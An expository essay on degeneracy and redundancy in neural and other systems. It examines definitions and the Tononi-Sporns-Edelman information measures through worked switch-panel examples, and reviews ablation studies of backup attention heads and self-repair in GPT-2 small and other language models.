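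The verdict of redundancy is hard to accept because it rests on matching responses to one sensory signal, which is only one context. Paclet and Duprat themselves describe redundant elements as equivalent in every context, and warn that behaviour in a single context can't distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. If the village's pump and tank both worked through a heat wave, that wouldn't show that the tank was a copy of the pump with respect to heat.

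The relation makes more sense if its third term is a range of contexts instead of a single perturbation. Let a(c) and b(c) be the outputs that two elements produce in context c, and let the equals sign mean "the same within the chosen tolerance". Judged by function alone, the elements are redundant over a range of contexts if a(c) = b(c) throughout it, and degenerate if a(c) = b(c) in some of the contexts but not in others. The gastric mill circuits are degenerate over a range that includes undisturbed activity, the hormone and the sensory signal, so the classifications no longer conflict. Under this definition, one clear difference in output rules out redundancy, but even after many matching results, the outputs could still differ in an untested context.

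The range must also include a span of time. In Paclet and Duprat's example, two motor units, each made up of a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls, may be interchangeable during a movement of a few hundred milliseconds. They may no longer be interchangeable after several weeks of different use, because muscle fibres change with use.

Their case for including the output is stronger. They discuss a simulated spinal circuit that moves an elbow. Without feedback from sensors in the tendons, the circuit can still make smooth movements, though they are slower and cover a smaller range. But it no longer produces the pattern of three bursts of muscle activity that normally accompanies fast movements. The tendon feedback is therefore necessary if the output is the burst pattern, but not if it is a smooth movement.

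### The comparison with solubility

Degeneracy depends on the grain, output and contexts that researchers choose, but Paclet and Duprat argue that it is still objective. They compare it to solubility, which exists only relative to a solvent but doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Table salt dissolves readily in water and hardly at all in cooking oil, so two people who disagree about whether salt is soluble may have different liquids in mind. Once they agree on the liquid, they can find out who is right by stirring some salt into it.

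There is no sharp line between soluble and insoluble, so chemists often report how many grams of a substance dissolve in a litre at a given temperature. Researchers can similarly report how many alternatives remain at each of several tolerances, as Prinz and colleagues did.

The chemical analogy works less well for the choice of terms. Water and oil are different substances whatever a chemist is interested in, whereas Paclet and Duprat accept that the observer chooses the output. A researcher who hoped to find degeneracy could nearly always find it by picking a fine grain and a loose output. One who hoped to find redundancy could pick a coarse grain and test very few contexts. This risk of bias doesn't make the answers subjective, and researchers could avoid much of it by naming the terms before they ran the experiment. In living things, some outputs also matter more than others whoever is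 observing, because the animal's survival depends on them.

### Structure and function

Paclet and Duprat propose a more radical solution to the problem that no two parts are identical, which is to ignore structure altogether. On their functional reading, only the overlap between two elements' effects counts. This makes both relations easier to measure, but it changes which cases count as degenerate or redundant. Suppose the village had two pumps of the same make on separate power lines. A fault on one line would stop only one pump, so the pumps would be degenerate on the functional reading. On the structural reading they are copies, unless the power line counts as part of the pump. Researchers who use the functional reading do not have to decide whether parts are identical, but they still have to decide where each part ends.

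The structural reading has the advantage of supporting predictions about untested contexts. Someone who knows that the pump runs on electricity and the tank on gravity can predict what a power cut will do, which would be impossible from only a record of both supplying water. Paclet and Duprat rely on such knowledge themselves when they infer that elements with different structures will respond differently once conditions change. They call this a biological inference, and it isn't certain in any particular case, as the gastric mill circuits' response to the sensory neuron shows. It therefore seems best to keep structural difference, at a stated grain, in the definition of degeneracy, and to treat divergence as evidence that the difference matters for the output.

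According to Paclet and Duprat, Goaillard and Marder (2021) use a third term, "functional overlap," when two elements share a function and each also has effects the other lacks, and apply it to most of the cases that others had called redundant or degenerate. The pump and the tank fit this description well. One neuron in *ApproxBrain* comes close, because it could partly substitute for another and also contributed independently to the circuit's accuracy. The term is useful when nobody knows whether two parts are the same in kind. But it doesn't describe their structure, so it gives no reason to expect that a shared flaw would disable both.

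### Alternatives within one system and across many

Unlike the pump and the tank, the circuits that Prinz and colleagues found do not back each other up. A lobster has only one set of synaptic strengths at a time, so it cannot fall back on the different set that produces the same rhythm in another lobster. Albantakis and colleagues define degeneracy as multiple sets of solutions that can produce very similar performance. This definition covers both cases.

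A simulation also does not show how much real animals vary. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the idea that neural circuits are built with widely differing parameters. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, holds that recordings from the pyloric system have confirmed the idea.

Bernard is mainly concerned with how such variation affects experiments. Neuroscientists often assume a single rule y = f(x), so that a treatment x has the same effect y in every animal, apart from measurement error. Bernard proposes y = fᵢ(x), where i stands for the individual animal. A drug that blocks one current might then weaken the rhythm in one animal and have no effect in another. An average over the animals could describe none of them, as with patients who rely on different systems for the same task.

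An alternative found in another animal can become a kind of backup if the system can switch to it. Bernard suggests that a network that lost a current might preserve its rhythm by readjusting its other properties. This would protect the animal only if some mechanism made the adjustment, and perhaps only after a delay. The two gastric mill circuits need no such mechanism, because one ganglion can already run either of them.

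The same ambiguity arises for artificial networks. Paclet and Duprat describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network from one step to the next. Huang's team compared independently trained networks in pairs, by their weights, by the dynamics of their activity, and by how widely their errors varied on inputs unlike any in training. These measures are defined only for a population of networks, so they can show whether training tends to arrive at one solution or many, but not whether one part of a trained network can perform the function of another.

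The team also found that more demanding tasks made the networks' behaviour more similar but their weights more different, so variety in structure is a poor guide to variety in behaviour. This supports Paclet and Duprat's warning that researchers who measure only weights and activity would be measuring the spread of solutions and calling it degeneracy. The errors on unfamiliar inputs are more informative because they show what the solutions do in a context they were not trained for.

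### Other meanings of degeneracy

Biologists borrowed the word "degeneracy" from physics, where its meaning is fairly close to their own. In Bernard's example, an electric or magnetic field removes the degeneracy of two electron orbitals in the hydrogen atom, much as the hormone separated the two rhythms in the crab experiment.

Theories of causal emergence, which ask when a large-scale description of a system captures its causes better than a detailed one, use the word for a loss of information. *Quantifying emergent complexity* defines a degeneracy coefficient as

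degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n,

where H(E) is the entropy of the system's effects and n is the number of its possible states. Take a system with four equally likely states. If each leads to a different next state, H(E) is 2 bits and the coefficient is 0. If all four lead to the same next state, H(E) is zero and the coefficient is 1. In that case nobody can tell from the present state what the previous one was, and Paclet and Duprat note that this sense of degeneracy counts as a defect. The coefficient doesn't depend on whether the four states would have different effects in another context.

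In mathematics, "degeneracy" often marks a special case in which some quantity vanishes, as *Variability of Neuronal Responses* explains. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn from data, uses the word in roughly this way. A setting of a network's parameters is degenerate if moving away from it in some direction doesn't change the function the network computes, at least to a first approximation. For example, suppose a tiny network computes y = abx, where x is the input and a and b are the weights. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give y = 6x, as does every other setting where ab = 6.

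Paclet and Duprat call this the reverse of their own criterion, because parameters that compute the same function on every input can't diverge. This is true if the only contexts are inputs, but not if they include changes to the weights. Adding 1 to a turns the setting (2, 3) into y = 9x and the setting (1, 6) into y = 12x, so the same damage, or the same step of further training, can make two networks that matched on every input compute different functions.

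## The information measures of Tononi, Sporns and Edelman

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to calculate how redundant and how degenerate a system is. Their measures use only the effects that elements have on an output, which is the functional reading that Paclet and Duprat adopt. Because the measures leave out how the elements are built, they give different results from the structural definitions on some very simple systems.

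### Noise as a test of causes

The system consists of n elements, together called X, and an output sheet O. The output sheet is a group of elements whose activity represents the system's behaviour. It receives signals from X but sends none back. The measures of degeneracy and redundancy both depend on how much information each subset of X gives about O.

Since mutual information alone doesn't show what causes what, Tononi and his colleagues intervened in the system instead of only observing it. They injected random noise of fixed variance into one subset of elements, with no correlation between the noise in different elements, and measured the mutual information between that subset and the output. Then they did the same for other subsets. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, explain why this gives the information a direction.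 If nothing in the system varies beforehand, the mutual information between the elements and the output is zero, so whatever appears after the noise must come from the noise. (The number of subsets doubles with each added element, so the full calculation is practical only for small systems.)

### R and D_N for four switch panels

The redundancy measure adds up the information that the elements give singly and subtracts what they give as a whole:

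R(X;O) = Σ_i I(X_i;O) − I(X;O).

The degeneracy measure compares groups of every size with the whole:

D_N(X;O) = Σ_k [⟨I(X^k;O)⟩ − (k/n) I(X;O)],

where k runs from 1 to n, X^k is a subset of k elements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of that size. If every element made its own separate contribution, half of the elements would on average give half of the information, and a graph of information against subset size would be a straight line. D_N adds up how far the actual averages lie above that line.

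Suppose a system has four wall panels with two switches each, and its output is a set of lamps. As with a staircase light, flipping any switch connected to a lamp switches the lamp between on and off. Injecting noise into a panel means setting each of its two switches by a fair coin toss while leaving the other panels alone. Each lamp the panel controls is then equally likely to be on or off, and the positions of the panel's switches determine which. A group of panels therefore gives 1 bit for each lamp that at least one of them controls.

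Suppose first that each of the eight switches has its own lamp, so the panels are independent. Next, suppose all four panels control the same two lamps, so they are copies. Finally, suppose there are four lamps, a, b, c and d, and the panels control a and b, b and c, c and d, and d and a. The panels then form a ring in which each shares one lamp with each of its neighbours.

| Average information in bits from | Independent | Copies | Ring |
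|---|---|---|---|
| one panel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| two panels | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| three panels | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| all four panels | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| D_N | 0 | 3 | 3.33 |

In every system the information from the single panels adds up to 8 bits, so R is 8 minus the total. In the ring, the straight line used for D_N runs through 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. A single panel gives 2 bits, which is 1 above the line. Four of the six pairs are neighbours and reach three lamps, while the other two are opposites and reach all four. The pairs therefore average 3.33 bits, which is 1.33 above the line. Any three panels reach all four lamps and give 4 bits, which is 1 above the line. D_N is the sum of these excesses, 3.33 bits.

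The ring is the degenerate system of the three, at least in its effects. Two neighbouring panels can replace each other when the output is the lamp they share, but not when it is one of the other lamps. The measures rank the systems as their inventors would want, with more redundancy in the copies and more degeneracy in the ring, though the ring's lead in D_N is only a third of a bit.

Tononi and his colleagues simulated neural networks with different connections. In networks whose elements were not connected, the average information rose linearly with subset size, so D_N was zero. According to Paclet and Duprat, D_N was low in a fully interconnected network despite heavy overlap, because all the elements influenced the output in the same way. D_N was high in networks whose elements had both overlapping and separate effects.

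### Why copies do not score zero

It would be natural to conclude that D_N is low for redundant systems as such. Paclet and Duprat draw this conclusion from another way of writing the formula:

D_N(X;O) = Σ_k [(k/n) R(X;O) − ⟨R(X^k;O)⟩].

The first term is the share of the whole system's overlap that a group of k elements would have if overlap grew in proportion to size, and the second is the overlap that such groups actually have. The formula is correct and follows from the earlier one, since the single contributions cancel. Paclet and Duprat then argue that small groups of copies overlap as much as the first term predicts, so the second term would offset the first entirely in a fully redundant system.

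For the four copied panels, R is 6 bits, so the proportional shares for groups of one to four are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 bits. The actual overlaps are 0, 2, 4 and 6 bits. The differences are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to the 3 bits in the table. The terms can't cancel in groups of one, because a single element has no overlap, while its proportional share is R/n, which is positive whenever R is positive.

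In general, let M be the total information that the system gives about the output. If the elements are exact copies, every group also gives M, and

D_N = Σ_k (M − kM/n) = M(n − 1)/2.

This is also the highest value any system with the same total information can reach, as long as information never falls when a group gets larger, because no group can then give more than M. Copies are therefore the most degenerate systems possible for a given total, with a D_N of 1.5 per bit of that total, compared with 0.83 for the ring.

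So copies score low only because their total is low. Four panels with two switches each could control eight lamps, but the copies control only two. This presumably also explains the low score of the fully interconnected network, since units that all affect the output in the same way can't give much information about it. Paclet and Duprat are right that redundant systems tend to have low D_N among systems built from elements of equal capacity, but wrong that the overlap itself cancels out.

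The comparison at equal capacity does become clearer in larger systems. A lamp controlled by r of the n panels contributes r − 1 to R and

(n + 1)(r − 1) / (2(r + 1))

to D_N. With ten panels of two switches each, ten copies have an R of 18 and a D_N of 9. A ring of ten panels and ten lamps has an R of 10 and a D_N of about 18.3, twice as much as the copies. The small margin in the example is therefore partly an effect of its size, but small systems are the ones for which researchers can calculate D_N in full.

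The averages at each subset size are more informative than their sum. When the elements are copies of one another, the excess over the straight line is greatest for single elements and then declines steadily, because one element already provides all the information. If each lamp has exactly two switches, the excess per lamp is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)), which is greatest when k is half of n.

Kocaoglu and Alexander observed a peak of the second kind in simulated networks of ten on-off nodes joined by randomly chosen logical rules, a common model of how genes regulate each other. The excess was largest when they perturbed about five nodes. They suggest that perturbing half of the nodes gives the best chance of hitting one of the structures that share a function. But the excess has to be zero for an empty group and for the whole system, and overlap between pairs is enough to put the peak in the middle.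 Whatever the explanation, the position of the peak is evidence against a network of pure copies.

### Pairs and idle elements

Most of the biological evidence concerns pairs, such as two duplicate genes, or the adhesion molecule and the enzyme that both help to guide nerve fibres in the fruit fly. For two elements the sum in D_N has only one term that isn't zero, the one for single elements:

D_N = [I(X_1;O) + I(X_2;O)]/2 − I(X;O)/2 = R/2.

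This holds for any two elements. If two panels control the same two lamps, R is 2 and D_N is 1. If they share only one lamp, R is 1 and D_N is 0.5. The panels that control the same lamps score higher on both measures, and D_N is half of R in each case, so it adds no information. D_N therefore can't separate degeneracy from redundancy in a pair. The distinction requires at least three elements, so a double knockout can't supply the data for it, however precisely the experimenters measure their output.

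Adding elements to the description raises D_N even when those elements do nothing. If someone mounts four more panels on the wall beside the ring without connecting them to any lamp, R stays at 4, but D_N rises from 3.33 to 6 because the idle panels lower the straight line faster than they lower the averages. A researcher who divided the same system into more parts, or included more idle elements, would report more degeneracy. Values of D_N are therefore hard to compare between systems with different numbers of elements.

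Kocaoglu and Alexander found a different problem with inactive parts. When they cut connections in their networks, D_N at first rose, although damage ought to destroy shared functions. They suspected that the rise came from nodes that had lost their connections and no longer changed state. A node can also be constant because its function is very robust, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two cases. When they gave every node a 0.05 probability of flipping at random, D_N fell as they cut more connections and was lowest when none were left. They conclude that the measure works only if all the units vary.

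Their networks also differ from the original set-up in that the output consisted of five nodes picked at random from the same ten, so a perturbed node could be part of the output it was supposed to influence. In one set of simulations, the results formed separate clusters according to whether the perturbed nodes and the output nodes overlapped. A node in both groups shares information with itself, and this part of the total isn't evidence of a causal effect.

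### Overlap minus synergy

D_N has a third form, which is the most helpful one for seeing what a negative value means. Every subset of k elements leaves behind a complementary subset of n − k elements, so the averages can be summed in complementary pairs. An empty subset gives no information, and adding it to the sum changes nothing. The straight line is symmetric too, since k/n and (n − k)/n add up to 1. Each pair then contributes the information from the two parts minus the total, and because every split turns up twice, the sum must be halved:

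D_N(X;O) = ½ Σ_k ⟨I(X^k;O) + I(X − X^k;O) − I(X;O)⟩,

with k now running from 1 to n − 1 and X − X^k standing for the elements outside the subset.

In the ring, separating one panel from the other three gives 2 + 4 − 4 = 2 bits. Separating two neighbours from the other two gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and separating one opposite pair from the other gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. The averages for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 2.67 and 2, and half their sum is 3.33, as before.

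The expression in the brackets is the information the two parts duplicate, minus the information they give only together. Paclet and Duprat point out that R is also a net balance of this kind. Suppose two people both see one coin, and each also has a private coin the other can't see. The output records how the common coin landed and whether the private coins match. Each person gives 1 bit about the output, and the two together give 2 bits, so R is zero. The bit of overlap from the common coin cancels the bit of synergy from the private coins. A value of zero therefore doesn't show that the parts are independent.

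When synergy outweighs overlap, D_N is negative. Kocaoglu and Alexander mention earlier studies that found negative values in more realistic models of neurons and genes, and write that the biological meaning of these values remains unclear. In their own simulations, the values for single networks were sometimes negative, but the averages over 1,000 simulations never were. Those single values need not reflect synergy, because each came from only one subset of one network. For example, if two independent elements give 1 bit and 3 bits, the weaker one is 1 bit below its proportional share, so perturbing only that element would give a negative value. Averaging over both elements gives zero.

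Li and Yi (2016), in *Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II*, use the two-part form for networks described by differential equations and set any negative result for a split to zero. They also take the largest value over every possible choice of output, because such networks have no fixed output. The resulting number depends only on the network, but it no longer indicates which function the parts share. Li and Yi interpret the expression in the brackets as the extent to which two parts perform the same function despite differing in structure. The copied panels are a counterexample, since the expression equals 2 bits for every way of splitting them.

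### The link to complexity

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had earlier defined a measure of complexity with much the same shape as D_N. As given in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, it is

Σ_k [(k/n) TC(X) − ⟨TC(X^k)⟩],

where TC, the total correlation, is the amount by which the separate entropies of the elements exceed their joint entropy. It involves no output. Complexity is low if all the elements are independent and also if they are all synchronized. It is highest in between, when small groups are close to independent but the system as a whole is not.

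Whitacre reports that whenever Tononi and his colleagues increased the degeneracy of a network in their 1999 simulations, its complexity also increased by a large amount. They suggested that this connection might hold in complex systems generally.

Li and Yi turned this into a theorem, that high degeneracy always yields high complexity. They define complexity as the mutual information between two parts of the system, averaged over all splits in the same way as degeneracy. The central step can be seen from an identity. For two parts A and B,

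I(A;O) + I(B;O) − I(A,B;O) = I(A;B) − I(A;B|O),

where the last term is the information that A and B share once the output is known. This term can't be negative, so for each split the contribution to degeneracy is at most the contribution to complexity. It follows that the average can't be larger either.

The identity assumes that all of the terms describe one system with one pattern of variation. Li and Yi meet this condition by adding noise to the whole network at once. In the original procedure, each subset gets its own noise in a separate run, so the identity doesn't apply. For example, no switch panel influences another, so if all of them receive independent noise, they share no information and their complexity is zero, yet D_N is 3.33 for the ring. The 1999 simulations established that degeneracy and complexity went together in the networks that the team examined, whose elements did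 influence one another, but this doesn't follow from the definition of D_N.

### One subset at a time or everything at once

The two ways of injecting noise can give opposite answers for the same system. An example is a staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs, which implements the logical function XOR. If the upstairs switch stays fixed and someone flips the downstairs one at random, the downstairs switch determines whether the light is on, so it gives 1 bit of information about the light. The same is true of the upstairs switch when the downstairs one stays fixed. The two switches together also give 1 bit, so R is 1 and D_N is 0.5.

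If both switches vary all the time, neither alone gives any information about the light, because the other makes it unpredictable. Together they still give 1 bit, so R is now −1 and D_N is −0.5. The same wiring has gone from pure redundancy to pure synergy. For the four copied panels, D_N likewise goes from 3 to −3.

In other systems the difference is less extreme. Take a lamp that is on if at least one of two switches is on, so that O = X_1 OR X_2. With the second switch off, a fair coin toss for the first gives 1 bit about the lamp, and likewise the other way round. When both vary, the lamp is on in three cases out of four, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Noise injected into one subset at a time therefore gives

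R = 1 + 1 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits.

If both switches vary throughout, learning the position of one gives only 0.31 bits. It settles the matter if the switch is on and leaves the lamp at even odds if it is off. Then

R = 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.19 bits.

A third option is to hold the other switch on instead of off. The lamp then stays lit whatever the first switch does, so each switch alone gives no information, and R is −0.81. Because the result depends on the resting state of the elements that receive no noise, anyone who reports R or D_N should state it.

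(The lamp is also an exception to the ceiling on D_N. One switch gives 1 bit but both give only 0.81, so information falls as the group gets larger. D_N is half of R, or 0.59, while the ceiling for this total would be 0.41.)

Perturbing one switch while the other is off shows what it can do when nothing else is turning on the lamp, much as a double knockout shows whether a gene matters once its partner is gone. Varying both throughout shows how much each contributes while the other changes. The first method is clearly better suited to questions about backup. With the second, if the elements vary independently of each other, R can never be positive, because independent sources don't duplicate information. By the identity above, D_N can't be positive either, since I(A;B) is then zero for every split. Under this kind of noise, the measures can detect overlap only between elements that influence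 one another or have a common influence.

In *Quantification of degeneracy in biological systems*, Li, Dwivedi and colleagues (2012) used noise to excite a model of a cell's signalling network with two receptors. Crosstalk between the pathways, which let one compensate for the other, yielded high degeneracy, but redundant components did not. The result fits Edelman and Gally's view that degeneracy and redundancy are distinct. The method may also have contributed to the result, because crosstalk makes pathways vary together, and parallel copies without crosstalk may have had little shared variation for the measure to detect. To separate the two explanations, one would have to perturb the pathways one at a time and see whether the redundant components still scored low.

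Kocaoglu and Alexander's second set of simulations lies between the two methods. Perturbed nodes flipped with a probability of 0.25, and all nodes had the background probability of 0.05. This solved their problem with constant nodes but also changed what was being measured, so the two sets of values are not strictly comparable.

### What the choice of output does to D_N

Paclet and Duprat propose to use D_N to find out how much the body adds to the degeneracy of the nervous system. A researcher would perturb the same elements of a spinal circuit and calculate D_N twice, with movement as the output and with muscle activation as the output:

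ΔD_N = D_N(X;O_movement) − D_N(X;O_activation).

Different combinations of muscle forces can produce the same movement, so some solutions that differ in activation become equivalent at the level of movement. Paclet and Duprat predict a positive difference. They add that a negative difference would be an error, because a step that loses information can't reduce the number of solutions that count as the same.

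This reasoning would be correct if D_N counted equivalent solutions, but D_N measures information about the output in bits, so a step that loses information can lower it. If the limb is in a plaster cast, activation still varies with the noise, and D_N may well be positive for it. The limb doesn't move, so no subset of elements gives any information about movement, and D_N for movement is zero. The difference is then negative without any error. A cast is an extreme case, but the same happens whenever many elements shared the lost information. For example, if one of the two lamps controlled by the four copied panels burns out, D_N falls from 3 to 1.5.

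The proposal is still worth testing, because the sign of the difference would show whether the muscles and joints mostly remove the neurons' separate effects or their shared ones. But a negative difference would have to count as a possible finding.

### Degeneracy and redundancy as properties of beliefs

The rival definitions of Sajid and colleagues, which apply to beliefs about causes, treat degeneracy as flexibility and redundancy as a cost. If P stands for the beliefs before an observation and Q for the beliefs after it, degeneracy is the entropy of Q, redundancy is the distance from P to Q, and

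redundancy = cost − degeneracy,

where the cost is the average of −log P(s) over the causes s, weighted by Q.

In their example of lifting a cup, suppose someone initially gives the right hand a probability of 0.9, and afterwards considers both hands equally likely. Degeneracy is then 1 bit. The cost is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 3.32, or about 1.74 bits, which leaves a redundancy of 0.74 bits. If the person had considered both hands equally likely from the start, degeneracy would still be 1 bit but redundancy would be zero. For a given cost, more degeneracy means less redundancy. R and D_N have no such trade-off, and in a set of copies D_N is always half of R.

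Sajid and colleagues calculated both quantities for simulated subjects who had to repeat a word they heard. The model contained a superfluous option, the past tense "read", which sounds the same as "red". Removing it lowered redundancy from 5.63 to 1.75 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and degeneracy from 1.98 to 1.34. The theory predicts the drop in redundancy, but the size of the effect is uncertain because practice probably accounts for some of the difference. The first figures are averages over 500 trials during learning, while the second come from ten trials after it.

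The team then damaged the model that had no superfluous option. They weakened the connections that link beliefs to sensations, those that carry beliefs from one moment to the next, or both. Redundancy rose by 6.97 nats after the first lesion, 0.99 after the second and 10.17 after both, more than the single effects combined. But degeneracy also rose, from 1.34 nats in the intact model to 4.30 with both lesions, because damage made the beliefs less certain. By contrast, disconnecting one panel from the ring of four, while still counting it as an element, lowers D_N from 3.33 to 1.67 bits.

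## What happens when attention heads are removed from a language model

Most of the evidence on backup heads comes from one task in one model, GPT-2 small, which was released in 2019 and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Researchers refer to each head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The task is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely mistake is to repeat "John", the subject.

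In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates. As the output, they used the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

### How the model picks the name

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together produced 87 percent of the logit difference when the team ablated all the others. The heads work in three stages.

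The first stage detects that "John" occurs twice. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads detect the repetition less directly, using the output of previous token heads. The previous token heads store at "went" the information that the preceding word was "John", and this information leads the induction heads to attend from the second "John" to "went".

In the second stage, four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 operate at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and copy information that the first stage stored there, mainly the position of the first "John" and to a lesser extent the name itself. This makes later heads attend less to the subject.

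Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, complete the task. They also work at the last word, attend to the names earlier in the sentence, and copy what they attend to. The S-inhibition heads cause them to attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the head's top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

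Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### The eight backups

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once to check that there were no others. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name was due but not which one. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads now had a large direct effect on it. They set aside the heads that already belonged to another group, kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2 percent, and called them backup name movers. They describe the 2 percent threshold as arbitrary.

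The eight heads do different things in the intact model:

| Heads | Attend mainly to | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | the correct name | the correct name |
| 10.2, 11.9 | both names equally | both names |
| 11.2 | the first mention of the subject | the subject |
| 9.7 | the second mention of the subject | unclear |

In the main text, Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 as copying the subject, but in their appendix they say it writes negatively, which would lower the subject's logit and so help the correct name. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name while the name movers are present. It must write something different once they are removed, since the team selected only heads that then supported the correct name.

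A backup head can change its output only in response to the removal of heads in earlier layers. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so 9.0 and 9.7 receive the same input and produce the same output whether or not 9.6 and 9.9 are present. Their effect on the logits can still grow, because the final normalization divides by a different number or a later MLP transforms the same output differently. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to the loss of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9, which come after all three name movers, can respond to the loss of any of them.

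Wang and colleagues note that the backup heads which became the main contributors after the removal had already raised the logit difference slightly before it. After the removal, the negative name movers reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 began to increase it. Most of the name movers and backups also help to predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no indirect object, so the backups probably have functions outside this task.

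Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, confirmed this on more general text, where the backups sometimes move names even when no heads are removed. They also found that the backups start moving names in the indirect-object task when given the input that the name movers normally get. They suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act first and cancel it. If so, removing the name movers leaves the cue in place for later heads. This explanation can't apply to backups 9.0 and 9.7, which don't come after any of the name movers.

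### Whole layers and single heads

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

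McGrath et al. (2023) removed whole attention and MLP layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, and compared each layer's direct effect on the model's favoured token with its total effect. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most layers it was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

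When McGrath and colleagues removed layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit from the removed layer's direct effect to the later layers' response explained 92 percent of the variance between prompts. But nearly all of the response at that depth came from MLP layers that had been lowering the favoured token's logit and now lowered it less. Removing whole layers also can't show whether one head performed the function of another.

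It is unclear why training would produce such behaviour, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without offering evidence, that training itself sometimes breaks a component temporarily, so a network that can compensate would learn better.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models. They tested the models on up to a million tokens of text like their training data, instead of prompts written for one task. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect and its total effect on the logit of the correct token.

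Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head, and for some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

They did find two partial ones. The first is the final normalization, because removing a head usually reduces the divisor σ and so increases every remaining contribution. If σ′ is the divisor after the removal, the logit changes by

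(σ/σ′ − 1) × (original logit) + (σ/σ′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization recovers more than half of the head's contribution without any other component responding. On average across many layers, normalization made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda warn against taking this figure as exact, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of the repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.

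The effect of normalization is partly an artefact of how a head is removed. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the normalization divisor shrank on 91 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero.

The other explanation is that a small number of MLP neurons compensate for the removed head. Among the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer, the one that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one particular head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Which neuron this was depended on the text.

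### How much of the work the backups take on

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and measured how the contributions shifted. They used zero ablation and one main sentence template, with 96 prompts in each of four runs, so their figures differ somewhat from the earlier ones. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29. The table below gives rounded figures, and its second-to-last row shows what the attention heads leave unexplained.

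| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Without name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples, but it starts at 0.57, more than a fifth of the whole logit difference. Gong and colleagues nevertheless call these heads dormant. Their example is head 10.6, which goes from 0.07 to 0.21, about average for the group. Removing all eight backups but keeping the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.30, slightly more than removing the name movers does. If we measured importance only by the damage from removal, it would be hard to say which group backs up the other.

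The other 133 heads gain slightly more than the backups do, and they include the negative name movers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair consists of components opposing an answer less once the signal for it weakens.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the backups' larger contribution by removing the name movers and holding the eight backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.72, so the backups' response to the removal matters. All of this further drop must come from the six backups in layers 10 and 11, because the other two, 9.0 and 9.7, give the same output whether or not the name movers are removed.

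However, two thirds of the original logit difference survives even when the backups can't respond. If nothing had responded, almost none of it would have been left, because the name movers had directly contributed 2.52 of the 2.57. So the backups' adjustment accounts for perhaps a quarter of what the network restores. That share might be higher if the remaining heads hadn't been able to compensate for the frozen ones.

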